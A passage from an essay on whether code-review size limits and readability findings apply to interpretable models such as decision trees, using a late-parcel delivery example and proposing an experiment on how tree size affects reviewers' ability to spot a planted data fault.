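The contrast with ordinary code has limits. Programmers also write rules that misunderstand the business and use numbers that nobody can explain, and some models have an intended behaviour that a team can write down and check. Kohler and colleagues give the example of a simulated lunar lander, where software can search for any situation near the ground in which the policy would push the craft downwards. Unlike a handful of tests, this search covers every situation in the chosen range. They point out that the problem of choosing questions that cover all the risks is still unsolved. Only someone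 who already knew about the van would think to ask about heavy local parcels.

### When a limit changes the model

A limit on code mainly restricts how people write a program, since a programmer can split a long function without changing its behaviour. A limit on a model's size also restricts what the model can express. Cutting a decision tree from 30 leaves to eight, for example, usually changes its predictions.

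The effect of that restriction on performance varies by task. In Kohler's experiments, simplifying the policy for the lunar lander did not hurt performance until the policy became very simple. In the video game Pong, policies had to be fairly simple to win at all. But none of the simple policies could master Seaquest, a game in which the policy receives 180 numbers describing the screen at each step. A universal limit on leaves or bytes would leave performance unchanged in some cases and rule out every working model in others.

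A limit on Cognitive Complexity has the opposite weakness, because someone can meet it without simplifying the model. Removing the `else` lines halves the score of `late_risk`, but the reviewer still has the same eight predictions to judge. For a tree, limiting the number of leaves or the depth would be better, because rewriting the code changes neither.

### Which findings carry over

Findings about how people trace conditions carry over best, because reading a decision tree written as code also means tracing conditions. In both settings, readers benefit when they can skip branches that do not apply, and they struggle with negation. Piltaver and colleagues found that checking a negated statement against a tree took longer and caused more errors, and that negation had a larger effect than adding leaves or lengthening the path.

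The benefit of good names probably carries over too. When Piltaver's team replaced the names of attributes and classes with meaningless ones, respondents rated the tree as clearly harder to understand. These ratings are opinions, but they agree with Hofmeister's experiment on names in code. A model's inputs often have names such as `x17`, and replacing these with descriptions is an easy improvement that people wouldn't need to make to meet a size limit.

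McCabe's original use of cyclomatic complexity, to count the tests a program needs, also applies to trees written as nested branches. The late-parcel tree scores 8, so a tester needs eight parcels to see every prediction once. Checking them shows whether the program returns the predictions in the tree, but not whether those predictions are right.

The numerical limits do not carry over. Nobody derived 24 lines, a score of 15 or a 400-line change from tests with models, and the evidence for them is weak even for code. Review rates also don't show how long it takes to check a model's logic. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would finish the 23 lines of `late_risk` in under five minutes, but she could spend days asking drivers and checking records to find out why heavy local parcels seem safer.

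A size limit for finding faults in models needs its own experiment. Researchers could plant a fault like the owner's van in a set of delivery records and train trees with 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves on them, with the fault affecting one visible branch in each tree. People who know the delivery business would each review one tree for the same amount of time, and the researchers would count how many found the fault. Half the participants would first write down the risks they expected for several kinds of parcel. If fewer people found the fault in larger trees, that would directly support a size limit. If writing down expectations made more difference than the number of leaves, the shop would do better to change how its reviewers work than to shrink its model.
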